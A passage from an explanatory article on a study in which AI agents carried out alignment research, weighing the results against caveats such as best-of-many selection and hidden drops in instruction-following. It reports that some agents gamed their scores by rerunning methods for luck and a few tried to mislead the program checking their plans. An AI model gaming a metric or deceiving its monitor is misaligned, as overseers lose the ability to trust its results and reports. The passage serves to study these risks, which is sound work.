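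This wasn't a fair contest, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The agents could see their results and try again, but the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the best would look about eight points better than average. The agents also did less well on some behaviours, closing only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs on flattery with the full set-up.

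The methods that improved safety may also have weakened other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But their test of instruction-following could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, and scores on it fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but it is suspicious that all ten scores fell. Christiano would expect this pattern, in which the scores that agents try to raise go up while something that people check less precisely gets worse.

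Some agents also tried to cheat, which a monitoring system caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In a few, it tried to mislead the program that checked its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating, but they warn that an agent that pursues a high score more strongly might be harder to catch.

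In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already had some alignment training.

These results count against the idea that AI will improve at everything except alignment. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that already had good tests, which is where AI's bias toward measurable goals should make it strong. They say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge, such as working out whether a model is hiding what it knows. Agents also can't practise on a kind of failure that nobody has noticed yet.

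Time is another difficulty. An agent could try hundreds of ideas in this study because each took about half an hour to train. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and testing for it would take at least as long. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Groups of agents may add to the problem. In another study that Anthropic describes, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.
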